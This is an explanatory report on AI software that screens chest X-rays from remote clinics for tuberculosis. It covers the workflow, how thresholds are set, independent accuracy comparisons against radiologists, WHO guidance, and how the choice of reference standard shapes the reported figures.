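# AI reading of tuberculosis chest X-rays sent from remote clinics: accuracy, workflow and accountability

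## How is a chest X-ray from a clinic without a radiologist read for tuberculosis?

Tuberculosis (TB) is an infection with the bacterium *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*. It spreads through the air when someone with active disease coughs or talks. It most often attacks the lungs, a form called pulmonary tuberculosis. Antibiotics, typically taken for six months, cure most patients. TB still killed around 1.13 million people in 2025, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures reported in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026). Thirty countries account for 88% of all cases, and India alone for about a quarter.

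Health workers commonly refer people for a tuberculosis (TB) test when they have had a cough for more than two weeks. But over 80% of people with TB report no such cough, and over 60% report no cough at all, according to *Bridging the analog divide* (2026), a study of screening software and printed X-ray films. A chest X-ray can show lung damage in people who feel well, so WHO now recommends it for screening.

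A chest X-ray alone cannot confirm TB, however. The image records how much radiation got through the chest. Healthy lung is mostly air and comes out dark, while inflamed or scarred tissue comes out pale. TB produces pale patches, but so do pneumonia, lung cancer and scars from TB that healed years ago. *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey* followed people in Zambia and South Africa whose X-rays were abnormal although a survey had found no evidence of TB in them. Confirmatory tests detect the bacterium itself in sputum, the mucus a person coughs up from deep in the lungs. A laboratory either grows the bacterium from the sputum (culture) or detects its DNA with a rapid molecular test such as Xpert.

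Taking an X-ray has become much easier than interpreting one. A portable machine, a computer and a battery pack fit into a few bags, and the operator need not be a doctor. The images are normally read by a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, and poor countries have very few. In Michigan Public's *AI steps in to detect the world's deadliest infectious disease*, an NPR story from 2025, Lucica Ditiu of the UN-hosted Stop TB Partnership describes countries with fewer than five radiologists, all of them in the capital. Хусаинов (2026) explains in a Russian-language report, *ИИ может снизить стоимость скрининга на туберкулёз в сельских районах*, that rural clinics in the Philippines can have a working machine but nobody nearby to read its images. These clinics send the image to a distant radiologist or wait for one, and the patient may have to make a second trip and lose a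 day's work.

### The path of one image

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software reads a chest X-ray and gives a score for signs of TB. Central reading means that a program or a person in one place interprets images from many sites. In this report, a remote clinic is a site that can take a chest X-ray but has nobody trained to interpret it.

At a clinic without a radiologist, a technician takes a single image through the chest, from front to back or back to front. The machine saves it as a digital file, usually in DICOM, the standard medical format, which keeps full image detail along with data about the patient and the machine. The next step depends on the product. *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, a 2021 practical guide from the Stop TB Partnership, describes the most common set-up, in which the file goes over the internet to a server, possibly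 in another country, where the software analyses it. The software mainly produces an abnormality score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and a heat map, which is a copy of the X-ray with colour over the areas the software marked as abnormal.

The software then compares the score with a threshold, which the programme running the clinics can change, and the result goes back to the clinic's screen. PATH's *Diagnosing TB earlier with AI-enabled X-rays* reports that health workers at Hamisi Sub-County Hospital in western Kenya identify possible cases within minutes using an AI-enabled portable machine. A person who scores above the threshold gives sputum for a confirmatory test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a screening project in Tondo, a district of Manila, that worked this way, with Xpert as the test. People below the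 threshold normally get no sputum test unless there is another reason for one, such as their symptoms.

The score is not a probability. A score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance of TB, and an image that scores 0.4 is not necessarily twice as likely to show TB as one that scores 0.2. Scales also differ between manufacturers, and even between versions of the same product, so a 0.5 from one program may mean something quite different from a 0.5 from another. The heat map also needs some caution, because when the Stop TB Partnership published its guide, there was hardly any independent data on how accurately the software locates an abnormality.

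One morning at a health centre in Boniaba, Mali, Diakité Lancine, who works for a local nonprofit and is not a doctor, X-rayed a mother with a cough. Within seconds the software returned a picture with several red patches, and Lancine took a sputum sample for the laboratory. According to Michigan Public, he then sent her home to fetch her five children, and the software flagged three of them. WHO does not recommend CAD software for anyone under 15, so using it on the children fell outside its advice. The programme reports that it now collects about half as many sputum samples as before, because it no longer asks people whose X-rays look clear for one.

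Lancine's own computer ran the software, so his image never went to a distant server. Many products can now run offline like this, for places with a poor connection or none. The things that matter most for trusting the reading are still controlled centrally. Every laptop with the same version runs the same model, which the manufacturer trained elsewhere, so a weakness in that model affects every site. A programme will often set one threshold for many clinics. The manufacturer also decides when to issue an update, and a new version can shift the scores, so an old threshold may no longer give the same results. Somebody also has to get the update onto each offline laptop.

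### Who reads the image

A clinic without a radiologist can send every X-ray to one elsewhere. The radiologist examines the whole chest and writes a report, which may mention a tumour or an enlarged heart as well as TB. Each reading takes up the radiologist's time, and the clinic has to wait its turn.

If software reads the X-ray alone, the clinic doesn't have to wait for a radiologist. It acts on the software's score before any doctor looks at the image, and a nurse or technician collects the sputum. A programme can also have software read every image and a radiologist read some of them, perhaps those that score above the threshold, those close to it, or a random sample. The choice of sample determines which mistakes the radiologist can catch. A radiologist who sees only flagged images can correct false alarms but can't find cases the software missed.

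The Stop TB Partnership calls the idea of AI replacing health workers "rather simplistic" and lists jobs that software can do alongside radiologists, such as moving abnormal images to the front of the queue or checking quality. Many remote clinics, however, have no radiologist. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, makes this point about refugee camps in Chad, where the practical alternative to using the software is leaving the X-rays unread.

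### How pixels become a score

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Most modern CAD software runs this grid through a deep neural network, a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. In the classic design for images, the first layer slides small filters across the picture, each a grid of, say, three by three numbers. At each position, the program multiplies the filter's numbers by the brightness values underneath and adds the results. A filter with negative numbers on the left and positive numbers on the right gives a large total wherever dark tissue on the left meets pale tissue on the right, so running it over the whole picture produces a map of such edges.

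Later layers apply the same operation to the maps from earlier ones. Edges combine into textures and outlines, and these into larger patterns, some of which occur often in lungs with TB. The final layer multiplies the strength of each pattern by a weight and adds the results to get one number, *z*. A common last step turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*). A *z* of 0 gives 0.5, 3 gives about 0.95, and −3 about 0.05.

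Training sets the filters and weights, which in the simplest case start out as random numbers. Developers run thousands of X-rays through the network, each labeled TB or no TB, and measure how far each score is from its label. An algorithm then adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, images with a TB label tend to get high scores and the others low ones. Building such a model has become cheap. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that one for a hospital in Sri Lanka took a few months and less than $50,000.

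A high score means that an image resembles those labelled as TB in training. The score comes without reasons a doctor could check, because the software calculates it from a huge number of weights that have no medical meaning individually. The only way to measure the software's accuracy is therefore to run it on X-rays from people whose true condition is known and count the errors.

### Counting the errors

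Sensitivity and specificity describe the errors of any reader, whether software or human. Sensitivity is the share of people with TB whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without TB whom the reader clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have TB, and it matters most to someone who has just received a positive result.

Suppose a programme X-rays 10,000 people, 50 of whom have TB, and reads the images with software that has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

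| | Has TB | Does not have TB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 45 | 2,985 | 3,030 |
| Software clears | 5 | 6,965 | 6,970 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The software finds 45 of the 50 people with TB and misses 5. It also raises 2,985 false alarms, because 30% of the 9,950 people without TB score above the threshold. The positive predictive value is 45 out of 3,030, or about 1.5%, so nobody should start treatment because of a flag alone. The reading is still useful, because it changes the chance of TB from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 67 for people flagged and 1 in 1,394 for people cleared. The laboratory then has 3,030 sputum samples to test instead of 10,000.

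The positive predictive value is this low mainly because so few of the 10,000 people have TB. WHO distinguishes screening, which checks people whether or not they feel ill, from triage, which sorts people who have come to a health facility with symptoms or a known risk. WHO reports that, in its evidence, typically fewer than 5% of people in screening have TB, compared with 10 to 20% in triage. If 1,500 of the 10,000 people had TB instead of 50, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would rise to about 35%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, because screening tends to find earlier disease, which is fainter on an X-ray.

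*AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that a programme in Delhi's slums X-rayed 168,568 people aged 15 and over between July 2025 and March 2026. Software from the Indian company Qure.ai flagged 18,377 of them. Of these, 16,866 completed a molecular sputum test, which confirmed TB in 877, or 5.2% of those tested. The other 1,511 never completed the test. The software flagged 10.9% of people, far fewer than the 30% in the invented example, so the programme had many fewer false alarms for each case found. Only flagged people were offered the sputum test, so we cannot tell from these figures how many cases the software missed or calculate its sensitivity.

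### WHO's recommendation

*X-rays and AI could transform TB detection in South Africa* (Daily Maverick, December 2020) reported on the guidance in which WHO first endorsed computer-aided detection (CAD) software for TB. The full guideline followed in March 2021. It concluded that the software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays, for both screening and triage, in people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO recommends TB screening (WHO, 2021). The recommendation is conditional, meaning WHO judges that the benefits probably outweigh the harms but that the right decision may depend on the setting. WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

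The evidence came from three independent evaluations of CAD4TB, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR. WHO's expert panel did not know which product was which. For each product, the evaluators chose the threshold that gave 90% sensitivity against laboratory-confirmed TB, then compared the resulting specificity with the performance of human readers. Results for both software and humans varied widely between places, and they overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference between the two. The panel also argued in the software's favour that X-rays in many clinics are read by a general practitioner without radiology training, who may well do worse than the readers in the studies.

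The recommendation has limits that matter to a remote clinic. It covers only front-on digital images, and WHO did not know whether it would hold for older film X-rays. The panel also had no data on how well the software handles other lung diseases, so a low TB score should not reassure anyone about cancer. The software does not make the diagnosis. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, stress that it belongs in a pathway with confirmatory tests and clinical oversight.

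By 2021 newer versions had replaced all three products that WHO had assessed, and competitors were arriving. In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for a new evaluation, which FIND, a Geneva-based diagnostics organisation, carried out. In June 2025 WHO approved six products for screening people aged 15 and over (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025). The approval did not set a universal threshold. The 2021 recommendation still stands, and WHO (2025) repeated it in a later guideline, again as conditional.

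### How widely programmes use it

Macpherson, Miller and colleagues surveyed national TB programmes between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening* (2025), and 60 countries replied. Of the 42 that used chest X-rays for screening, 14 used CAD software, and only four of those used it for most of their screening. Eleven programmes had not heard of the technology. The most common obstacles were cost, poor infrastructure and bad internet connections, which are all bigger problems for a remote clinic than for a city hospital. Countries rated remote communities a low priority for screening more often than any other group, although most countries with a high TB burden rated them a high priority.

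Use has grown since then. Ditiu said in 2025 that over 80 low- and middle-income countries were turning to AI to screen for TB, but her figure does not distinguish national programmes from small pilots, so it is not directly comparable with the survey. The Global Fund's *How AI Is Accelerating the Fight Against an Ancient Killer* (2025) reports that the fund spent more than US$193 million on AI-enabled TB screening in more than 20 countries between 2021 and 2025.

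The software is also getting cheaper. In July 2026 the global health agencies Unitaid and CHAI announced agreements with two manufacturers, DeepTek and Delft, that cut its cost by up to 65% for public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries, according to EATG's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026). Buyers pay a yearly fee for each connected X-ray device, however many images it takes.

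## How accurate is the software, and how does it compare with radiologists?

A programme can make CAD software as sensitive as it likes by lowering the threshold. At a threshold of zero, the software flags everybody, so it misses nobody but saves no laboratory tests. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the matching specificity. To compare products fairly, researchers usually measure their specificity at the same sensitivity, often 90%, as the evaluators did for WHO's 2021 guideline.

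### WHO's targets

In 2014 WHO asked for a simple triage test with at least 90% sensitivity and at least 70% specificity, and researchers still judge CAD software by those two numbers. Since then, programmes have begun to screen whole communities where perhaps 1 person in 100 has TB. At 70% specificity, these programmes would have to collect sputum from nearly a third of the people who don't have TB.

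WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests*, issued in August 2025, bases its new accuracy targets on two goals. Screening and confirmatory testing together should find at least 60% of the people with TB, and about 5% of those sent for a confirmatory test should have the disease. Modellers at the University of Amsterdam worked out how accurate a screening test must be to meet both goals, and found that three kinds of test could do so. The minimal accuracy targets apply where 1% of people have TB, and the optimal targets where 0.25% do.

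| Kind of test | Minimal sensitivity / specificity | Optimal sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate enough to use alone | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% |
| Sensitive, used with a second screening test | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% |
| Very specific, used alone | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% |

For the high-specificity test, WHO accepted as a minimum a process that finds only 50% of cases. It reasoned that a cheap, portable test might still help in places that have no screening now.

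A remote clinic that takes one X-ray and asks everyone who scores above the threshold for sputum is using the software alone, so the new minimum is 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Among 10,000 people, 100 of them with TB, a test that just meets the 2014 target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity finds 90 cases and wrongly flags 2,970 people. Raising specificity to 80% reduces the false alarms to 1,980 and increases the share of flagged people who have TB from 2.9% to 4.3%.

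WHO wrote the profiles to guide developers of all kinds of new tests. It calls the criteria "indicative rather than absolute", so CAD software that does not meet them can still be worth using.

### Independent tests of competing products

WHO approved the six CAD products after FIND's evaluation, two months before it published the new profiles. An outside body has to run such an evaluation on images the manufacturers have never had, because software tends to do better on X-rays it was trained on. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* calls it essential to keep the test images away from developers.

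WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), the policy statement that contains FIND's report, treats community screening and screening in health facilities as separate uses, with separate results. A product can do well in one and poorly in the other. WHO's announcement, which EATG republished, neither ranks the six products nor gives their sensitivity and specificity. A buyer can tell from approval that a product met WHO's standard, but not by how much it exceeded it.

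In *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026) compared seven products on X-rays from 3,901 adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. All had come to an outpatient clinic after coughing for at least two weeks. With sensitivity set at 90%, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. Among 1,000 people without TB, the best product would wrongly flag 265 and the worst 691.

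CAD4TB did best, at 73.5% (95% confidence interval 71.9% to 75.1%). The interval shows how much the figure might have varied by chance with a different sample of people. Three of the seven products, CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR, passed 70% and so met WHO's 2014 target, while DrAid, Genki, InferRead and Radify did not. None reached the 80% in the new profiles.

This good result applies less directly to screening, because everyone in the comparison had been coughing for weeks. WHO's new profiles advise that anyone with TB symptoms skip screening and go straight to a confirmatory test. A clinic with enough sputum tests to follow that advice would need the software mainly for people without symptoms, whose X-rays are harder to read. Where tests are scarce, the software is still useful for sorting patients who cough.

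### Software against radiologists

A radiologist makes the same trade-off as the software. One who reports every faint shadow will miss few cases and raise many false alarms.

In a comparison of twelve products with human readers, eleven radiologists from the UK, the US, India and Nigeria read 774 chest X-rays. The radiologists from each country divided the full set between them. The researchers counted the answers in two ways. The strict count treated an X-ray as positive only if the radiologist saw signs that suggested TB, while the broad count included any abnormality.

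For each group of radiologists, the researchers adjusted each product's threshold until its sensitivity matched the group's, then compared specificity. The last two columns below give the result for Lunit's INSIGHT CXR.

| Radiologists | Strict count: sensitivity / specificity | Broad count: sensitivity / specificity | Lunit's specificity, strict | Lunit's specificity, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
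| UK | 78.7% / 76.7% | 87.2% / 63.4% | 84.7% | 79.5% |
| Nigeria | 77.1% / 75.8% | 86.8% / 61.1% | 85.1% | 79.7% |
| US | 68.6% / 84.3% | 92.3% / 47.3% | 88.4% | 68.4% |
| India | 67.1% / 83.3% | 82.6% / 73.6% | 89.1% | 83.5% |

The UK radiologists had the highest sensitivity under the strict count, at 78.7% (73.2% to 83.5%), with a specificity of 76.7% (72.9% to 80.3%). At the same sensitivity, Lunit had a specificity of 84.7% (81.3% to 87.7%), the highest of the twelve products. Eight others had specificities between 74.2% and 84.1%, most of them level with the radiologists. The other three were clearly worse, and RADIFY had the lowest specificity, at 41.2% (36.9% to 45.6%).

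The US readers' accuracy depended heavily on the rule for acting on a report. Under the strict count they found 68.6% of the people with TB (62.6% to 74.2%). Under the broad count they found 92.3% (88.3% to 95.2%), but their specificity fell from 84.3% to 47.3% (42.9% to 51.7%). They read the X-rays only once, and in most of the people they missed under the strict count, they had seen an abnormality but attributed it to another disease. A clinic that asks a distant radiologist "is this TB?" will therefore get a different error rate from one that takes sputum whenever the report mentions any abnormality.

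The table is poor evidence about how radiologists differ between countries. Only two readers were American, and one of them read 724 of the 774 images, so the US row is almost entirely one person's results. The eleven readers had between 7 and 27 years of experience, and some saw thousands of TB X-rays a year while one saw about fifty. Neither experience nor yearly volume had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but with so few readers a real effect could easily go undetected.

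The method also favours the software somewhat. The researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results, to match a particular group of humans, but a clinic has to choose its threshold before it knows who has TB. Lunit's threshold was 0.745 when matched to the UK radiologists under the strict count, and 0.152 when matched to the Americans under the broad count.

*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, a 2021 study from Viet Nam, came to similar conclusions. It compared the products with an expert TB clinician and a less experienced one, who each read a library of X-rays without knowing the Xpert results. Six products performed as well as the expert. A seventh, from Infervision, matched only the less experienced clinician, and the other five matched neither. Only the products from Qure.ai, Delft Imaging and Lunit were significantly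 better than the less experienced clinician. Manufacturers have since released newer versions, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between products was still wide in 2026.

### Results from screening in communities

The software appears less accurate among people whom health workers seek out. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, combined data from five South African projects that looked for TB in communities between 2016 and 2023. In a case-control design, they selected 501 people with a positive Xpert or culture result and compared them with 938 people who were negative on both. They tested CAD4TB version 7, which scores images from 0 to 100.

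| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.4% (88.1–92.7) | 44.9% (42.5–47.3) |
| 10 | 85.4% (83.0–87.8) | 54.1% (51.7–56.5) |
| 24 | 76.2% (73.9–78.6) | 70.6% (68.2–73.0) |
| 50 (set by the manufacturer) | 62.1% (59.7–64.5) | 89.7% (87.3–92.1) |

No threshold came close to achieving both 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The manufacturer's default threshold of 50 missed 190 of the 501 people with TB (38%).

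Human readers did no better on these X-rays. When an expert counted any abnormality as positive, sensitivity was 85.6% (82.3% to 88.6%) and specificity was 49.8% (46.5% to 53.0%), slightly worse than the software at a threshold of 10. When the expert counted only signs of active TB, sensitivity was 70.7% and specificity was 63.5%, and the software was better on both measures at a threshold of 24. Many of the software's errors here are probably due to the limits of chest X-rays, since the expert made about as many errors on the same images.

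Scott and colleagues also estimated the results of screening 10,000 people, 100 of them with TB. Giving everyone an Xpert test would find 65 cases, because sputum tests miss some people. Running the software first, with a threshold of 5, would find 59 cases with 5,545 Xpert tests. It would also cut the number of people wrongly diagnosed with TB from 198 to 109, since fewer healthy people would take a test that is occasionally wrong. The cost for each patient found and started on treatment would fall from $4,698 to $3,745. At a threshold of 50 it would fall to $2,207, but the programme would find only 40 of the 100 cases. The estimate leaves out the cost of missed patients infecting others, so it makes the high threshold look cheaper than it is.

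*Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025) tested InferRead DR Chest on 1,890 X-rays from a 2017–2018 case-finding project. Xpert or culture had found TB in 289 of the people X-rayed. The researchers sent the images to the manufacturer, which analysed them on its own server without seeing the laboratory results. They do not say which version of the software it used.

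At a threshold of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, sensitivity was 90.3% (86.3% to 93.5%) and specificity was 39.2% (36.8% to 41.7%). The software flagged 1,234 people, of whom 261 had TB. A programme using this threshold would have avoided about a third of its sputum tests and missed 28 people with TB. Somwe and colleagues conclude that the software needs more training before anyone uses it for screening in this population. They note that CAD4TB and qXR had performed better on people from the same project.

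### Why the figures differ so much

CAD4TB had a specificity of 73.5% in the seven-country comparison and 44.9% in the South African communities, both at about 90% sensitivity. The two teams may have used different versions of the software, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in the participants and how the researchers chose them.

Symptoms are one reason, since people without them tend to have the earlier disease that screening finds, which is fainter on an X-ray. In the South African study, 57% of the people with TB had no symptoms. The researchers compared accuracy in people with and without symptoms using the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with TB has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give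 1. CAD4TB's AUC was 0.85 (0.82 to 0.88) among people with symptoms and 0.79 (0.76 to 0.82) among people without.

The people the software misses may be less infectious than those it finds. Scott and colleagues classed 44 patients as probably infectious because they had bacteria visible under a microscope, coughed out live bacteria or had cavities in their lungs. The software flagged all 44 at a threshold of 5 and 41 at a threshold of 10. This is encouraging for a programme that wants to stop TB spreading, but the test was partly circular, because cavities counted as a sign of infectiousness and are also among the easiest things to see on an X-ray. With only 44 patients, the true sensitivity for such patients at a threshold of 5 could be as low as 92%.

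The Lusaka project does not fit this pattern neatly, because 91.5% of participants had at least one symptom, yet specificity was only 39.2%. The product may be part of the explanation, since InferRead's specificity was also below 70% in the seven-country comparison. The mix of patients may also have contributed, since 37% had HIV and 24% had had TB before, and CAD software tends to do worse in both groups.

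The way researchers choose the people without TB can also distort a study's estimate of specificity. Including a high proportion of cases in a case-control study doesn't change sensitivity or specificity, because researchers calculate sensitivity only from people with TB and specificity only from people without it. In the South African study, 35% of participants had TB, far more than in any real community, but this did not distort either figure.

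Suppose that 1,000 people do not have TB. Of these, 200 have scars or some other abnormality on their X-ray, and the software flags 100 of them. The other 800 have clear lungs, and it flags 20. Its specificity is 88%, because it clears 880 of the 1,000. Now suppose that a study includes all 200 people with abnormal X-rays but only 200 of those with clear lungs. The software flags 100 people in the first group and 5 in the second, so its specificity falls to about 74%, even though the software and the threshold are the same.

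The South African study drew its controls from people who had symptoms, a risk factor for TB or an abnormal X-ray, and about half the controls had a chest abnormality. The software's measured specificity is therefore probably lower than it would be in a programme that X-rayed everybody. Scott and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that leaving out people with normal X-rays or no symptoms makes specificity look much worse than it is.

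Testing sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray can also make sensitivity look too high. In the national survey used in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, people with no symptoms and a clear X-ray gave no sputum, so any TB among them went undetected. Laboratory tests are also an imperfect measure of who has TB, which affects every figure in this section.

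Reported accuracy also depends on the choice of threshold, so a manufacturer can truthfully advertise 90% sensitivity or 90% specificity for the same product, as the South African results show. Most studies choose the threshold using the same X-rays they use to measure accuracy, but a threshold that gives 90% sensitivity in one group may give 80% or 95% in another. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a 2026 paper on how well the software reads different groups of patients, cites an early review which found that researchers rarely fixed a threshold in advance and often tested software on data from the same source as its training images. A high AUC from such a study is a poor guide to how many patients a clinic will miss.

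### The good products and the weak ones

CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR have repeatedly done well. They were the only products to reach 70% specificity in the seven-country comparison, and only software from their makers beat the less experienced clinician in Viet Nam. In the test against eleven radiologists, INSIGHT CXR did better than every national group, while qXR and CAD4TB mostly matched them. However, CAD4TB had lower specificity than the Indian radiologists under the broad count (65.5% against 73.6%).

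For adults with a long-lasting cough, a good product with a suitable threshold finds TB on an X-ray about as well as a radiologist does. The case for the software is weaker for people without symptoms. To find 90% of those who have TB, a programme may have to test more than half of the healthy people as well, and X-rays will still miss some early disease whether software or a radiologist reads them.

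Several products on the market are much worse. When the researchers set all twelve products to the American radiologists' strict specificity of 84.3%, Lunit found 81.4% of the people with TB (74.0% to 87.5%) and RADIFY found 31.4% (25.8% to 37.4%). At the more sensitive setting used for the UK comparison, RADIFY found 78.3% of the people with TB but also flagged 58.8% of the people without it. Picking 58.8% of people at random would have found about 58.8% of the cases, so the software added fairly little. A clinic using it at that setting would send sputum from more than half of the people without TB to the laboratory and still send home about one in five people with TB.

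A remote clinic can't tell from the screen how accurate its software is, because a weak product produces the same kind of score and heat map as a good one. The CE mark, which lets a medical device be sold in Europe, is not a reliable guide either. The three weakest products in the radiologist comparison lacked it, but so did Nexus, whose specificity of 84.1% was almost the same as Lunit's. In 2026 WHO added TB software to a pilot of its own device assessments, according to its *prequalification medical devices* page.

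## What counts as the right answer when the software is trained and tested?

CAD software learns from X-rays already labelled TB or no TB. The label can come from a radiologist's reading of the image (a radiological reference) or from a laboratory test of the person's sputum (a microbiological reference). Developers also combine the two. For one early TB neural network, Lakhani and Sundaram used sputum results, radiology reports, radiologists' readings and clinical records from 1,007 people in the United States, China and Belarus, according to the review *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Drug Resistance Prediction*.

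Researchers must also choose a reference standard when they test the finished software, and the choice changes what their figures mean. Software with 95% sensitivity flags 95% of the X-rays that radiologists call TB if it is tested against their readings, but 95% of the people whose sputum grows the bacterium if it is tested against culture. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs*, a study of qXR, reports "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity because its reference was the majority view of three radiologists. Other studies use "sensitivity" for both kinds of comparison.

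### What manufacturers disclose about their labels

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding* that the Chinese company JF Healthcare trained its JF CXR-1 software on about 300,000 chest X-rays from township hospitals in several provinces, but they do not say who labelled the images. Qure.ai trained qXR mainly on DICOM files, but DICOM is only a file format and doesn't show how the images were labelled. In 2021, researchers who had used CAD4TB in South Africa noted that nobody had published the age, sex or health of the people in its training data. They suspected that the data included few people with early disease, because the available X-ray libraries came from patients whom clinics had diagnosed.

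The Stop TB Partnership publishes a profile of each product on an open website, but compiles the profiles from information the developers supply. A TB programme that wants to know how many training labels came from a laboratory will usually have to ask the manufacturer and trust the answer.

An independent test can measure the finished software's accuracy without this information, but knowing the labels would help a programme predict which patients the software is likely to miss.

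### One survey with two answers

The Vukuzazi health survey shows how far the two references can diverge. From May 2018, mobile camps in a rural district of KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, X-rayed 9,914 people aged 15 and over. CAD4TB scored each image in the camp. A senior radiologist then read all the images centrally, without seeing the scores or any information about the people. Participants were asked for sputum if they had symptoms, a score above the threshold or an X-ray the radiologist considered abnormal. The laboratory found TB in 99 of them.

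The radiologist had called 19 of those 99 X-rays normal and judged that only 30 of the other 80 had signs diagnostic of active TB.

If software trained on this radiologist's readings copied them perfectly, it would have 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity when tested against them. The developer could truthfully advertise those figures, but the software would find at most 80 of the 99 people with TB according to the laboratory (81%), even if it flagged every abnormality the radiologist saw. If it flagged only the X-rays that the radiologist considered diagnostic of TB, it would find 30%.

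Real software showed a similar gap in this survey. CAD4TB version 6, which the manufacturer has since replaced, was much better at recognising X-rays that look like TB than at recognising people with the bacterium in their sputum. Its AUC was 0.79 for the 99 people with laboratory-confirmed TB, compared with 0.96 for another 172 people in whom the radiologist saw signs of active TB but for whom there was no laboratory evidence of the disease.

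Some of the 19 "normal" X-rays may have had nothing visible on them, so the readings were not necessarily careless. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* found a similar proportion across 17 surveys, where an average of 83% of confirmed cases had an abnormal X-ray. Some of the 99 may also not have had TB. For 24 of them, the only laboratory evidence was a "trace" result, the weakest positive on the Xpert Ultra test, and experts disagree about what it means.

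### When human readers supply the answer

Radiologists often disagree about the same X-ray, as they did in the study that compared software with eleven of them. A single reader's label therefore depends partly on who that reader is, so researchers often use a panel of readers.

The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand (2025) tested CAD4TB version 7 on 1,012 X-rays. Three readers interpreted each image independently, and the majority view counted as the right answer. The readers agreed well on whether an image was abnormal, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. But a high kappa does not show that the readers were right, because they could all call an X-ray normal when the patient has TB that doesn't show on it.

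In 2020, local radiologists and the JF CXR-1 software both read X-rays from 3,705 outpatients at 13 township health centres in Zhongmu County, China. To determine the right answers, Cao and colleagues relied on a panel of one radiologist and two clinical experts, and counted an image as TB only if all three said it was.

| Reader | Sensitivity against the panel | Specificity against the panel |
|---|---|---|
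| Local radiologists | 32.9% (22.3–43.5) | 99.3% (99.0–99.6) |
| JF CXR-1 | 92.1% (86.0–98.2) | 94.5% (93.8–95.3) |

The software flagged 70 (92%) of the 76 X-rays that the panel called active TB, and the local radiologists flagged 25. This is good evidence that the software would draw attention to many suspicious X-rays that these health centres now overlook. It is much weaker evidence that the software finds 92% of people with TB, because the researchers lacked the money or staff to collect sputum from everyone.

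The panel also re-read only the images on which the radiologist and the software disagreed. Both classified 3,428 images as showing no active TB. If both missed the same case, the study would normally have counted it as correctly cleared, so the sensitivity figures for both are probably too high.

Cao and colleagues cite a much worse result for the same version of the software. In Ho Chi Minh City, with Xpert as the reference, its specificity was 41.0% at a sensitivity of 95.5%. The patients in the two places also differed, so the change of reference explains only part of the gap.

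The software's measured specificity also depends on which images without TB it is tested on. Before going to the health centres, the team tried the software on 277 typical images that experts had labelled. Its specificity was 100% when the comparison images were all normal, but 74.7% when they included pneumonia, old TB and lung nodules.

### What sputum tests miss

A sputum test is a better guide than a human reading of the X-ray to whether a patient has tuberculosis. But the test needs a sample with enough bacteria to detect, and many people with early disease can't cough up sputum or have very few bacteria in it.

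Esmail, Thienemann and colleagues (2026), in *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*, looked for such disease with PET–CT, a far more sensitive scan. CT combines many X-rays into a detailed picture of the inside of the chest, and PET shows where tissue is taking up a radioactive sugar, which can be a sign of inflammation. The researchers scanned 250 adults in Khayelitsha, a township of Cape Town, and followed them for a median of 4.7 years. All of them lived with someone who had drug-resistant TB, but none had symptoms or HIV.

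Only 160 of the 250 participants could produce sputum unaided. The researchers had the participants inhale salty mist to bring up more, a procedure called sputum induction, and eventually got samples from 249.

Six people had TB at the start. Xpert found one of them from ordinary sputum, and culture of ordinary sputum found another. The researchers found the other four only by culturing several induced sputum samples. A study that relied on Xpert testing of ordinary sputum would have labelled five of the six as free of TB.

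Such errors in the reference can make software seem less accurate than it is. CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit's software all flagged three of the four people who needed induced sputum. If the reference had been Xpert on ordinary sputum, those three correct flags would have counted as false alarms.

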